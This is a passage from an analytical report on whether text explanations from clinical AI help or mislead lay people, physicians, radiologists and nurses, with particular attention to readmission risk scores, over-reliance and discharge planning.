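Forms of advice that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. In every row the loss is about 1.6 or 1.7 times the gain, so the explanations seem to have made people follow the AI more without making them better at spotting its errors. The losses are larger than the gains partly because people started out right about 70% of the time, so they had more correct answers to lose than errors to fix.

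There is moderate evidence that text explanations are riskier than a prediction alone. Text increased both the gain when the AI was right and the loss when it was wrong, but each increase on its own could be due to chance. The gap between the effects of correct and incorrect AI advice was significantly wider with text than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03).

Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, people gained about 11 points more from text than from a heat map, and about 9 points more than from similar images. Lay readers apparently discounted poor explanations less when they were written as text.

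In one case, the AI called an irregular but harmless mole a melanoma, and the text included the words "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Xu and colleagues found few invented signs in the texts. More often, they found a vague criterion applied to a feature that was unclear or only partly present, which a reader without medical training had no way to notice.

When the AI was wrong, participants' confidence also matched their accuracy less well with text than with the other forms. In the MIT news article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that lay people were more confident in their wrong answers when a language model had helped them.

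### How accurate the AI must be before text pays

These figures allow a simple calculation. Text pays if its gain when the AI is right, multiplied by the AI's accuracy, exceeds its loss when the AI is wrong, multiplied by the error rate. If a is the accuracy, g the gain and l the loss, the condition is

g × a > l × (1 − a), or a > l / (g + l)

With a text explanation, the gain is 13.4 and the loss is 21.1, so the accuracy threshold is 21.1 / 34.5, or about 61%. A lay person using a less accurate AI with a text explanation would do better without the AI. For the bare prediction, the threshold is 14.6 / 23.2, or about 63%.

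A hospital that already shows its staff a score only has to decide whether to add text. Compared with the prediction alone, text improved lay people's performance by a further 4.8 points when the AI was right and reduced it by a further 6.5 when it was wrong. By these figures, adding text helps on average only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time (6.5 / 11.3).

| AI accuracy | Net change, prediction alone | Net change, with text |
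|---|---|---|
| 90% | +6.3 | +10.0 |
| 83% (as in the experiment) | +4.7 | +7.7 |
| 70% | +1.6 | +3.1 |
| 60% | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| 50% | −3.0 | −3.9 |

The other rows are based on the assumption that people would respond to each piece of advice the same way if the AI erred more or less often. That is doubtful, since people may stop trusting an AI that is wrong half the time.

The calculation also treats every mistake as equally bad. With AI help, accuracy on harmless moles rose by 11 points, while accuracy on melanomas hardly changed, so the average gain came mostly from fewer false alarms. If wrong advice that spoils a decision does three times as much harm as right advice that repairs one does good, the threshold for text rises from 61% to about 83%, which the AI in the experiment only just reached.

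An overall accuracy figure can also hide groups for whom the AI does much worse. A model may be right about 83% of all patients but only half of those whose earlier admissions were to another hospital. For these patients, a plain-language explanation would do more harm than good, and it may not warn the reader that the patient belongs to such a group.

### Physicians and medical students

The primary care physicians, who had six years of experience on average, had a harder task than the lay people. They had to name the disease in each photograph and could enter up to three diagnoses in order of likelihood. The AI was right in about 79% of cases. Without it, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and with it their accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy changed by no more than about 2 percentage points, whichever form of advice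 they received.

Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians can use correct advice and resist wrong advice. The lead author, quoted by Columbia DBMI, says that experts check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced readers may treat it as part of the evidence.

The result is weaker than it sounds, because nearly nine in ten of the physicians' first diagnoses were wrong, which left them little accuracy to lose. If they did as badly on the images where the AI erred as on the rest, following the AI every time could have lowered their accuracy on those images by only about 11.5 points. With so many first diagnoses wrong, most over-reliance would have consisted of replacing one wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI, which does not lower accuracy.

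Results can be less reassuring when a test counts how often people agree with wrong advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) cites an older study of 50 general practitioners, in which only 10% correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice on a skin problem.

Advice in the form of text improved the physicians' accuracy the least, by 17.7 points, compared with about 21 for a heat map or similar images and 25.8 for the prediction alone. The difference between text and the prediction alone could be due to chance. If it is real, the physicians' caution about the texts made them reject some correct advice as well as wrong advice.

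Text did improve the physicians' sense of when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with text. This is useful because doctors who tend to doubt their wrong answers know when to ask a colleague.

Lay people and physicians did different tasks, so comparing them directly does not isolate the effect of training. The researchers therefore gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They called participants deferential if they got right only images that the AI also got right. After adjusting for other differences, they found that the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. It was also 7.3 points higher among participants who knew less about skin disease.

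The definition of deference may inflate these differences, because each participant saw only two or three images with wrong advice. A doctor who ignored the AI completely but recognised only 11.5% of diseases unaided would miss the disease in all of those images about three times in four, and would then count as deferential. Students who recognise fewer diseases would be wrongly counted as deferential more often.

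### Text and heat maps on chest X-rays

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), which predates both language-model experiments in this section, compared text explanations with pictures on a task that participants could do reasonably well. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each X-ray, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The AI was right 70% of the time.

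Every participant judged 80 X-rays in four blocks of 20. In one block they saw only the AI's suggestion, and in the others they also saw a heat map, a text explanation, or both. The researchers told them that each block used a different AI, although the same model made all the suggestions. The model that generated the text explanations was trained on radiologists' reports, so its explanations read like theirs. To keep participants motivated, the researchers doubled the pay of the fifth who performed best.

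Across all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions. But when the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants were right 7.3 percentage points less often with text alone than with text and a heat map, and 6.2 points less often than with the heat map alone. Both differences were statistically significant, but only before correction for the number of comparisons in the study's main analysis. Overall accuracy can hide such differences because, when the AI is right 70% of the time, a gain of just over 3 points on right suggestions cancels a loss of 7.3 points on wrong ones.

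Participants agreed with the AI's suggestion 67.3% of the time when it came with a text explanation, and 63.8% on average in the other conditions. They also ranked text best on average, at 1.85, followed by the combination of text and heat map at 2.05, no explanation at 2.98 and the heat map alone at 3.11, although slightly more people put the combination first. They estimated that the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with texts, although the two were equally accurate by design. A hospital that chose the type of explanation these clinicians preferred could easily have picked the one that misled them most.

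Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was factually correct, separately from whether the suggestion was right. An explanation can be largely true and still support a wrong finding. When the suggestion was wrong but the text explanation was mostly true, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation. With heat maps, accuracy fell by 4.9 points when a good explanation accompanied a wrong suggestion or a poor explanation accompanied a right one.

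In the X-ray experiment, explanations of wrong advice were dangerous when they were mostly true. Discharge notes could pose the same danger. Every sentence in a note for the patient with the missing admissions could be faithful even though her score was too low. Better checking of the text removes false explanations, but those give an attentive reader some reason to doubt the score.

The combination of text and heat map worked best when the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice, with accuracy 7.1 points higher than with text alone. Kayser and colleagues infer that participants used both the text and the heat map to judge whether the AI was right. Participants took only slightly longer with the combination, at about 43 seconds per X-ray compared with 36 for the AI's suggestion alone. A discharge note has no picture, but a list of the facts the model used might serve a similar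 purpose.

### Three ways for a language model to explain a diagnosis

Text explanations vary widely, and the kind of text can matter as much as whether there is any. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 20 cases to each of 101 American radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each case had a short description and at least one scan, and the radiologist typed a diagnosis.

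One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, in one of three formats. The short answer gave a diagnosis with little or no reasoning. The list gave five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a brief justification. The third format, called chain of thought, gave step-by-step reasoning from the findings to a single diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's errors in. Because each format needed its own prompt, the share of wrong advice differed between the groups.

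| | Short answer | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with wrong advice | 25% | 35% (first on the list) | 20% |
| Accuracy compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Right advice followed | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Wrong advice followed | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges in the table reflect whether the explanation itself was correct. Only the step-by-step version produced a statistically significant gain over no AI. Its gain was 7.2 points larger than the short answer's and 9.7 points larger than the list's.

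Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors recognise the model's errors. This fits the figures when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with the short answer, because radiologists in the step-by-step and short-answer groups followed wrong advice about equally often. The step-by-step group received better advice and followed right advice slightly more often, which could account for much of its lead. GPT-4's step-by-step answers were wrong in only four of the 20 cases, so the 30% comes from roughly a hundred decisions.

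The researchers tried to remove the effect of better advice in two ways. The step-by-step version still did better in a regression that adjusted for whether the diagnoses and explanations were correct. In the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the radiologists scored 90% with the short answer, 96% with the list and 94% with the step-by-step version, which no longer had a significant effect. The researchers note that this second comparison leaves out the cases where the AI made the largest difference. The experiment therefore supports step-by-step reasoning over a list more firmly than it supports reasoning over a short answer.

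The result for the list is the most surprising, because doctors routinely consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. They still adopted the AI's first choice in most of the cases where it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop thinking about what is missing. A note that lists the main reasons for a risk score might likewise make a nurse less inclined to look for a reason outside the model, such as a daughter who has moved away. The experiment did not test this, but it is a good reason not to assume that more reasons make a reader more critical.

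Neither specialisation nor seniority changed the pattern much. The step-by-step group tended to do best both among radiologists with less than 12 years' experience and among those with more. The radiologists also rated the formats as similarly helpful, so asking them would not have revealed the danger of the list.

In these texts, GPT-4 gave reasons for its own diagnosis, so a gap in the reasoning could be a sign that the diagnosis was wrong. But a language model writing a step-by-step explanation of a readmission score would be explaining another model's output, as GPT-4V did in the mole experiment, and it can write a sound-looking argument for whatever number it receives.

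### Seeing the AI's answer first

The skin experiments also varied when participants saw the advice. Some made their own diagnosis, saw the advice, and then answered again. The others saw the image and the advice together, answered, and then reviewed their answer with the advice hidden. By the second answer, both groups had seen the same information.

Participants' final accuracy was practically the same whether they saw the advice first or later. The difference was 0.5 points for lay people and 2 points for physicians, and either could be due to chance. But the share of deferential participants tended to be higher among those who saw the advice first. For lay people it was 8.4 points higher on average, although this could also be due to chance. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, in the group that received text.

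Xu and colleagues take this as support for letting the clinician decide first. However, the physicians were split across eight combinations of format and order, with about 19 in each, so an increase of 19 points amounts to three or four doctors. The measure of deference also has the weakness described above.

By contrast, Spitzer and colleagues cite work on diagnostic decision support in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had little effect if they came later. The two findings are compatible because seeing the AI's answer first draws people towards it, which raises accuracy when the AI is right and lowers it when the AI is wrong. Which effect is larger depends on how often the AI is right about the cases that people find hard.

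Hospital software often determines whether a nurse sees the model's answer before or after she assesses a patient, without anyone having chosen that order. If her worklist is sorted by readmission risk, she sees the model's answer before she meets the patient. The order may matter less for deciding whom to visit than for judging what a patient will need at home, because the visit still gives her information the model lacked.

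### Older experiments on drugs and doses

Explanations do not always make advice more influential. In 2023, Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each doctor decided on 16 cases. In some they had no advice, and in others they saw what other doctors had prescribed, a dose suggested by an AI, or the AI's dose with the features that had most affected it. Of all the versions of advice in this section, the last is the closest to a chart of attributions.

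The AI's suggestion moved the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml per hour from what doctors prescribed without advice, and by 85 ml per hour when an explanation was added. For the blood-pressure drug, the explanation made no difference to the shift. In the blood-product study described earlier, however, a SHAP chart brought decisions closer to the advice.

Nobody knows the best dose for such patients, so the experiment could measure how much the AI influenced the doctors but could not separate good reliance from over-reliance. The doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5, but again their opinions did not predict whether they followed the explained advice. Some complained that the listed features made no physiological sense. Years of experience had no clear relation to how closely the doctors followed the AI.

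Nagendran and colleagues also summarise two earlier experiments that did include bad advice. In one, on choosing psychiatric medication, the researchers deliberately included poor recommendations, and explanations did not prevent clinicians from being misled by them. In the other, on medical images, specialists rejected poor advice considerably more often than non-specialists but were still sometimes influenced by it. Together with the skin and X-ray results, these experiments suggest that expertise in the task protects people from bad advice more reliably than an explanation does.

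### From a wrong diagnosis to a wrong risk

These experiments tested lay people, medical students and doctors, but no discharge nurses. The heart-attack experiment described earlier included 20 nurses, but its AI was always right. The skin experiments, run in 2024, also used an older language model, GPT-4V. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but their explanations of the remaining ones may be more persuasive.

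A discharge nurse partly resembles both groups in the skin study, the physicians and the lay people. She is an expert on the reasons in a note, since she knows what it means to go home alone with twelve medicines. She has much less basis for judging the number itself, because nobody at the bedside can see whether three admissions should give a risk of 30% or 20%. She may therefore question a strange reason, as a physician would, but accept a wrong percentage that comes with sensible reasons, as a lay person would.

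In the skin experiments, participants saw the same photograph as the AI and knew nothing else about the patient. A discharge nurse can learn more by asking the patient about other hospitals or telephoning the family. A plain-language explanation might prompt her to do so, or it might make further questions seem unnecessary. These experiments cannot show which, because participants had no way to find out more.

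The greatest difficulty in these experiments is deciding when a risk estimate is wrong. A single outcome cannot show this, whereas a biopsy can show that an AI misclassified a harmless mole as melanoma.

Nurses cannot quickly learn from experience on the ward whether the model's estimates are right, either. Suppose the model gives a certain kind of patient a 10% risk of returning to the hospital when the true risk is 25%. Among five such patients, there is still a 24% chance that none will return. If the 10% were correct, there would be a 41% chance that at least one would. Five patients are therefore too few for a nurse to tell a bad estimate from a good one. Among 50 such patients, the hospital would expect five returns based on the model's estimate and see about twelve. Chance would rarely produce that difference, so an analyst with a year of records can find the error.

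For the same reason, a hospital can't apply the 61% threshold from the mole experiment to a readmission model. In the worked example at the start, the model was "right" about 685 of 1,000 patients if each flag counts as a forecast of return, and this 68.5% accuracy seems to meet the threshold. But only 26% of the flagged patients returned, while 91% of the unflagged patients stayed out of hospital. A hospital that followed the rule literally would explain low scores and never high ones, even if the high ones were well calibrated.

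A proper calculation would count what nurses do with the scores, comparing the additional follow-up calls that a text leads them to make to patients who need them with the calls it leads them to cancel by mistake. It would also weight these calls by their consequences, since missing a call to a patient who then deteriorates at home is probably far worse than making an unnecessary one. None of the experiments in this section measured these effects.

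Researchers could create known errors for an experiment by changing the model's inputs. They would take a complete patient record, delete two admissions and recompute the score. This score would be too low compared with the one from the full record, whatever later happens to the patient. Nurses would read a case description in which a relative mentions the missing hospital stays. One group would see only the low score, another would also see a chart, and a third would also see a written explanation. The researchers would count how many nurses in each group kept the follow-up call, and compare the same groups on cases with complete records.

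A panel of experts could supply the right answer for decisions about where a patient should go, as geriatric specialists did in the study of surgical patients described earlier. This would be closer to the diagnosis experiments, but it would measure agreement with the panel. Deleting admissions provides a test more specific to discharge work. It shows whether a nurse who has learned a fact the model lacks will still act on it after reading a fluent explanation of the wrong score.

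## What nurses report, and what hospitals have observed

Nurses have compared explanations in a survey, judged AI-written summaries and worked with risk scores on wards. These studies are closer to discharge planning than the experiments on moles and X-rays, but they are weaker tests because none compared nurses who saw a score and its reasons with nurses who saw the same score alone.

### Which explanations nurses preferred

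Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, surveyed 32 clinicians in the United States, 25 of them nurses. The risk model used the notes from a patient's admission to intensive care to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. Each participant saw one example of each of four kinds of explanation, in random order.

| Explanation | How the researchers made it | How participants responded |
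|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words (LIME) | Software altered or removed words in the note and marked those that most affected the prediction | First choice of 12; 14 said the words matched their own thinking |
| Highlighted words (attention) | Software marked the 30% of words with the largest weights inside the model | First choice of nobody; 21 complained of irrelevant words |
| Similar patients | Software retrieved the three most similar past patients who had the predicted outcome | Built trust better than highlighting, but came last for use in practice |
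| Written rationale | GPT-4 gave its top three reasons for and against the predicted outcome | First choice of 15; 16 found it intuitive |

Participants liked the rationales because they were short, clear and close to the way clinicians reason. Eighteen said the rationales increased their confidence, while 12 said the same of the LIME highlights. Several thought a rationale could help them set priorities or plan treatment, and one compared it to the note a nurse writes for a doctor when time is short.

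They also had complaints. One found the argument from a medication allergy weak, and another wanted high doses of drugs that support blood pressure to be mentioned. Others wanted percentages, references to clinical guidelines or less jargon. Of the 15 who ranked rationales first, five expected them to save only minimal or moderate time. One participant said that highlighting saves time on a busy unit, while a rationale gives more depth when there is time to read it.

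Fifteen participants called the rationales accurate. In Hou and Wang's analysis, however, an explanation counts as accurate if it agrees with what clinicians expect, so it is plausible but may not be faithful to the model. GPT-4 received the admission note and the predicted outcome, but had no access to what had driven the prediction. Participants liked the attention highlights least, although these came directly from the model's own weights. Their dislike is understandable, because it doesn't help a nurse much to know that the model gave weight to "of" and "with", but the ranking doesn't show which explanation describes the model best.

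The examples of similar patients had a more serious flaw, because the software retrieved only patients who had the outcome the model predicted. If the model predicted death, a nurse would see three similar patients who had died, even if most similar patients had survived. Participants said this evidence helped them trust the system, but it could never contradict the prediction. The rationales at least included reasons against the predicted outcome, which might make a nurse stop and think about a wrong score, though the survey did not test this.

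The model was right for about 88% of test patients. Always predicting survival would have been right slightly more often, because about 90% of those patients survived. Participants could not have discovered this from four examples, and Hou and Wang had checked the examples to exclude obviously wrong or irrelevant content. The survey therefore shows what a group of mostly nurses likes to read once such content has been removed. Hou and Wang plan to study whether clinicians can use explanations to catch statements that a language model has invented.

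### A summary that the nurse and the model both read

NYU Langone's tool for predicting discharge to a skilled nursing facility produces its text before the prediction, unlike most of the systems described so far. A language model condenses the doctor's admission note into an "AI Risk Snapshot", which covers seven risk factors, such as the patient's living situation and ability to manage daily tasks. The snapshot is 94% shorter than the note. A second model then predicts the discharge destination from the snapshot alone.

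The researchers trained nine language models on the records of 3,000 patients and tested them on another 1,000. The models predicted more accurately from the snapshots than from the full notes. Nearly all the full notes were too long for the models to process, so some of the advantage may come from fitting the important facts into the available space.

A snapshot, unlike a text based on SHAP, contains everything the second model read, though it does not show how much each fact counted. If it says that a patient lives with her husband and the nurse knows that he died in March, the nurse can be sure that the prediction rests on a false input. William Small, who led the study, says in NYU Langone's later account that the summary gives the care team more context for deciding whether to trust a prediction. That is reasonable for mistakes a nurse can see, but omissions are harder to spot because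 the seven entries don't show what the first model left out.

Nurse case managers who read only the snapshots were 13.5 times more likely to flag a patient if the model's score was high. This figure measures agreement between the nurses and the model.

NYU Langone does not specify whether 13.5 is a ratio of probabilities or of odds, and the difference is large. If it is a ratio of probabilities, nurses flagged at most 7.4% of the low-score patients, since 13.5 times any higher share exceeds 100%. If they flagged 5% of those patients, for example, they flagged 67.5% of the high-score ones. If it is a ratio of odds, nurses might have flagged 20% of the low-score patients and 77% of the high-score ones. The odds would then be 13.5 times as high, rising from 0.25 to about 3.4, but the probability would be less than four times as high.

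Under either reading, when a nurse and the model rely on the same summary, their agreement is not independent confirmation. Suppose the summary omits the decisive fact for 10 patients in 100, and both the nurse and the model get those patients wrong. For the other 90, each errs 5% of the time, at random. They will agree about 91 patients and both be wrong about 10 of those, or 11%. If each made just as many errors overall but worked from separate information, so that their errors were unrelated, they would agree about 75 patients and both be wrong about two of those, or 3%.

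The test does show that experienced nurses' readings of the snapshots largely match the model's predictions. To confirm a prediction, a nurse would need another source, such as a visit to the patient or a conversation with the physiotherapist. The researchers are adding notes from the emergency department, physical therapists and wound care nurses to the inputs for the next version.

A similar feedback loop can form when a model learns from what nurses do. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes CONCERN, a system that estimates every hour whether a hospital patient is deteriorating. It relies on signs of nurses' worry, such as how often and when they assess the patient. This lets the rest of the team see a concern that might otherwise stay in the record. But if a nurse checks a patient more often because she is uneasy and then sees the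 score rise, the increase may reflect her own unease.

### Readmissions after a hospital introduced a score

NYU Langone now offers its prediction as an option in its electronic record system for internal medicine patients. The prediction expires after five days so that nobody plans a discharge using outdated information. There are no published results on whether it changes decisions, so evidence on that question has to come from other tools.

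In late 2018, Romero-Brufau, Wyatt and colleagues introduced a commercial tool to reduce readmissions at a Mayo Clinic hospital in La Crosse, Wisconsin, as described in *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Based Clinical Decision Support to Reduce Hospital Readmissions* (2020). Every morning it produced a report on each high-risk patient, with the factors behind the risk and suggestions from a list of 26, such as a referral to physical therapy or extra teaching before discharge. Staff put a purple dot beside the patient's name on the ward whiteboard and discussed the suggestions at the daily team meeting. Discharge planners also went through the suggestions with the doctors.

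The researchers compared six months with the tool to the same months a year earlier, and compared the same two periods at three similar hospitals that did not take part.

| Readmissions within 30 days | Year before | With the tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| La Crosse | 11.4% | 8.1% | −3.3 points |
| Three comparison hospitals | 9.3% | 8.8% | −0.5 points |

Subtracting the change at the comparison hospitals leaves a fall of 2.8 points, or a quarter of the starting rate. The comparison makes a regional trend a less likely explanation, but it cannot rule out other changes at La Crosse, and Romero-Brufau and colleagues acknowledge that other quality projects may have contributed. La Crosse also started from a higher rate than the comparison hospitals, and a hospital's rate tends to fall after an unusually bad half-year even without any intervention. La Crosse's rate over the ten months before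 the launch was 10.8%, somewhat lower than the 11.4% used in the main comparison.

The fall seemed to come entirely from high-risk patients, whose readmission rate dropped from 43% to 34%, while the rate for low-risk patients rose slightly from 5.0% to 6.1%. *Artificial intelligence in transitional care*, a 2026 review, repeats this finding. But the published figures are inconsistent. The tool rated 611 of 2,460 hospital stays as high-risk, about 25%. If 34% of those patients and 6.1% of the rest were readmitted, the overall rate would be about 13%, not the reported 8.1%. Perhaps the researchers counted readmissions differently for the two analyses.

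The makeup of the high-risk group may also have changed between the two periods. Judging by the sensitivity and specificity measured before staff began using the tool, it would have flagged about 17% of patients in the earlier period. If it flagged 25% during the pilot, the additional patients were probably closer to the threshold, and including them would have lowered the group's readmission rate even if care had not changed.

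Staff complained that the suggestions were often inappropriate or useless, and that very different patients received the same ones. Romero-Brufau and colleagues concluded that the tool's main value was in picking out patients for the team to discuss. They could not separate the effects of the prediction, the reasons and the suggestions, because staff received all three together.

The same researchers had a similar experience with a tool for diabetes patients in three outpatient clinics. *A lesson in implementation* (Romero-Brufau, Wyatt and colleagues, 2020) compares 45 staff surveys from before the tool was introduced with 38 from afterwards. Favourable answers on whether care was well coordinated rose from 11 to 21, and unfavourable ones fell from 14 to 3. Yet only 14% of users would recommend the tool. They most liked that it made the team talk about patients' needs, which a list of names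 might also have done.

In another case, readmissions fell after clinicians began using a risk score without explanations. *An AI-driven clinical care pathway to reduce 30-day readmission* describes a smartphone app for patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. The app used four inputs and returned only the patient's risk percentile, which the hospital used to adjust care. Before the app, 73 of 847 admissions (8.6%) led to a return within 30 days. Afterwards, 111 of 1,778 did (6.2%).

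That is a relative fall of 28%, about the same as the 29% at La Crosse before any adjustment for the comparison hospitals. The later period ran until July 2020, so it includes the first months of the Covid pandemic, when hospital use changed for many reasons. The two hospitals treated different patients, so nobody can work out the value of an explanation by comparing them. A fall in readmissions after a launch is no evidence that giving nurses reasons helped, because an equally large fall can follow the launch of a score shown without reasons.

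### What it would take to isolate the explanation

A randomised trial would rule out many of the other causes. Columbia University Irving Medical Center reports that researchers have already tested CONCERN in a cluster-randomised trial, in which groups of patients or wards are chosen at random to get a system. Small hopes for a randomised trial at NYU Langone that either hides or displays the prediction. A trial with only those two groups would measure what the prediction adds to usual care. Measuring what the explanation adds would require a third group that sees the prediction without the snapshot.

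Such a test would also need many patients if it measured readmissions. Suppose that 34% of flagged patients return when nurses see only the score, and that adding reasons would lower this to 31%. By a standard approximation, the trial would need about 3,900 flagged patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. La Crosse had 611 flagged patients in six months, so it would need more than six years to fill both groups, and longer if the trial randomized whole wards instead of individual patients. Researchers could get an answer sooner by recording what nurses do, such as whether they keep a follow-up call for a patient whose score is too low.

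Such a trial should also record whether nurses open the explanation. Shia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, studied a Taiwanese hospital where software assigned shifts and showed nurses SHAP explanations of their assignments. After an hour of training, 82 of the 156 nurses viewed the explanations at least once per scheduling cycle. In a survey, 122 nurses said the explanations helped them understand their shifts, 40 more than viewed them that often. Nobody tested whether the nurses understood the explanations, so a hospital cannot take the number of views as a measure of understanding. If about half the nurses don't regularly view explanations of their own working hours, a hospital also cannot assume they will read one for every patient.

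### Trusting a score and complying with it

Trust and compliance often go together, but working conditions can lead a nurse to act on a score she does not believe. In the earlier example, a patient's record lacks two admissions to another hospital, and the nurse, who has heard about them, does not believe the low score. If the hospital reserves follow-up calls for flagged patients and requires a written justification for every exception, she may still skip the call at the end of a long shift. Anyone who counts only decisions will record this as over-reliance, although she never believed the score.

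Black Book Research, a market-research firm, surveyed 202 nurses in August 2026. According to TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI*, only 38% felt safe overriding AI. About 57% said they had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions, and 56% said managers treat AI output as objective even when it lacks context. Just over half said their hospital uses data from AI systems in performance reviews or coaching.

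The survey covered many kinds of AI, including staffing software and tools that write notes, so the 38% is not specific to readmission scores. Even if the 202 nurses were a random sample, the true share could be from about 31% to 45%. Nurses who are angry about AI may also have been more likely to respond. The other 62% did not necessarily feel unsafe, since some may have been undecided or never have needed to override anything.

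Wells and Park (2026) describe similar pressures in *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute, an advocacy organisation critical of the AI industry. The report draws on focus groups with nurses. It opens with a fictional nurse, a composite of real experiences, who spends much of her night shift correcting AI-written summaries and orders. An "AI nurse" meant to make discharge easier leaves one of her patients confused about his follow-up appointments. Wells and Park argue that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible when a tool makes a mistake. Focus groups can show that some nurses work under these conditions, but not how many.

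Mingels and Penders (2026) found similar views on responsibility when they reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians largely left trust and accountability to their institutions, yet they reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with uncertainty or errors. A nurse in that position has a practical reason to follow the score, because she can point to the hospital's own tool if the patient deteriorates. If she overrides it, she may have to defend the decision alone.

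The interviews also suggest that developers may be explaining the wrong thing. The AI experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it within their existing work. A discharge nurse, for example, might need to know what a patient with a score of 30% is entitled to and what to check before relying on the score, neither of which can be learned from a list of attributions. But advice from a risk model may also disappoint nurses, as it did the staff at La Crosse.

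*Bridging the Gap*, a 2025 review, summarises interviews by Schwartz and colleagues with 17 hospital clinicians, including nurses, about a system that predicts deterioration. The clinicians' trust depended on whether they felt they understood the system and whether they thought it was accurate, and nurses differed little from doctors and other prescribers. An explanation can affect that kind of trust, for better or worse, but it has less effect on a nurse who already disbelieves the score and complies because of the paperwork.

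The explanation matters to that nurse mainly because it gives her something specific to dispute. A note that reads "Her estimate is low because her record shows no admissions in the past year" lets her reply that there were two, at another hospital. One nurse in the heart-attack experiment hoped to use explanations in a similar way. A fluent note can also work against her if a manager reads its sensible reasons and asks why she knows better. The laboratory experiments measured how far an explanation persuades people, but not the effect of this kind of pressure, because participants had no manager and no paperwork.

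### Reading the figures from wards and surveys

High rates of follow-up on a ward can reflect either trust or compliance. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice With Decubitus Risk Prediction Alerts*, Spoon, de Vroed and colleagues (2026) tried out a model on three wards of a Rotterdam hospital that predicts pressure ulcers and gave nurses a daily risk category for each patient. Of 128 patients with at least one at-risk prediction, 101 (79%) had a nursing care plan, as the hospital's protocol required.

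Some of those nurses surely found the prediction convincing. But the screen also showed whether each at-risk patient had a plan yet, nurse managers often reminded their teams, and the project team joined the daily meetings for the first two weeks. The pilot had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the 101 patients would have had a plan anyway. More reassuringly, Spoon and colleagues report that nurses who worried about missed patients kept looking for them independently, which is the opposite of automation bias. But a closely supervised pilot of a few months may not show what happens once the tool becomes routine.

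Research on nurses' experience has paid more attention to whether AI tools are useful than to whether nurses feel free to disagree with the tools. *Nurses’ Experiences Using AI in Clinical Practice* (Scott, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of nurses who had used AI at work. The studies most often covered usefulness and practical conditions such as training and compatible computer systems. Nurses made up most of the participants in only nine of the studies, and the search ended in September 2023, before language models became common in hospital records.

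Surveys taken at a single point in time also cannot show what causes what. *Nurses' Experiences With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study of intensive-care nurses, found that more experienced nurses reported more missed care. This may be because they get the most complex patients, or because they are quicker to notice and admit an omission. The researchers warn against reading any of their associations as effects of AI. Similarly, nurses in the Black Book survey who feel unsafe overriding AI may work in hospitals where they felt unsafe contradicting anyone before the software arrived.

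Pressure can also distort the records a hospital would use to check its model. In the Black Book survey, 49% of nurses said they use workarounds to reduce alerts, and 33% said they had become less willing to report a near miss. Suppose the nurse who knows about the missing admissions makes the follow-up call, catches a problem with the medicines and reports nothing. Her patient is not readmitted, so the low score looks correct in the hospital's data.

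## Explaining a risk score to the patient

If the hospital tells a patient which facts the risk model used, she can correct them, for example by pointing out two admissions to another hospital that are missing from her record and that the ward may not know about. But she may also read the reasons for her score as a list of things to change, and she will often read them at home with nobody to ask.

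### How the wording has to change

A nurse uses an explanation to judge a score and to decide who gets a follow-up call. The patient needs to know what will happen after she leaves, what she should do, and whom to call if something goes wrong. Her care team has to tell her these things, because attributions don't show what would help her.

Guidelines generally recommend that health information for patients be readable at a sixth-grade level (about age twelve). *Patient-Representing Population's Perceptions of GPT-Generated Versus Standard Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* cites research in which up to 88% of discharge instructions were too hard for the people who received them. Even short text can be unclear. In *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, Ngai, Bradbury and Homm (2026) showed 15 lay people a diabetes calculator with a chart of the main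 reasons for the estimate. One participant did not know that "T2D" meant type 2 diabetes, and another could not tell whether the percentage covered the next ten years or a lifetime. An explanation of a readmission score therefore has to state that the risk covers the 30 days after discharge.

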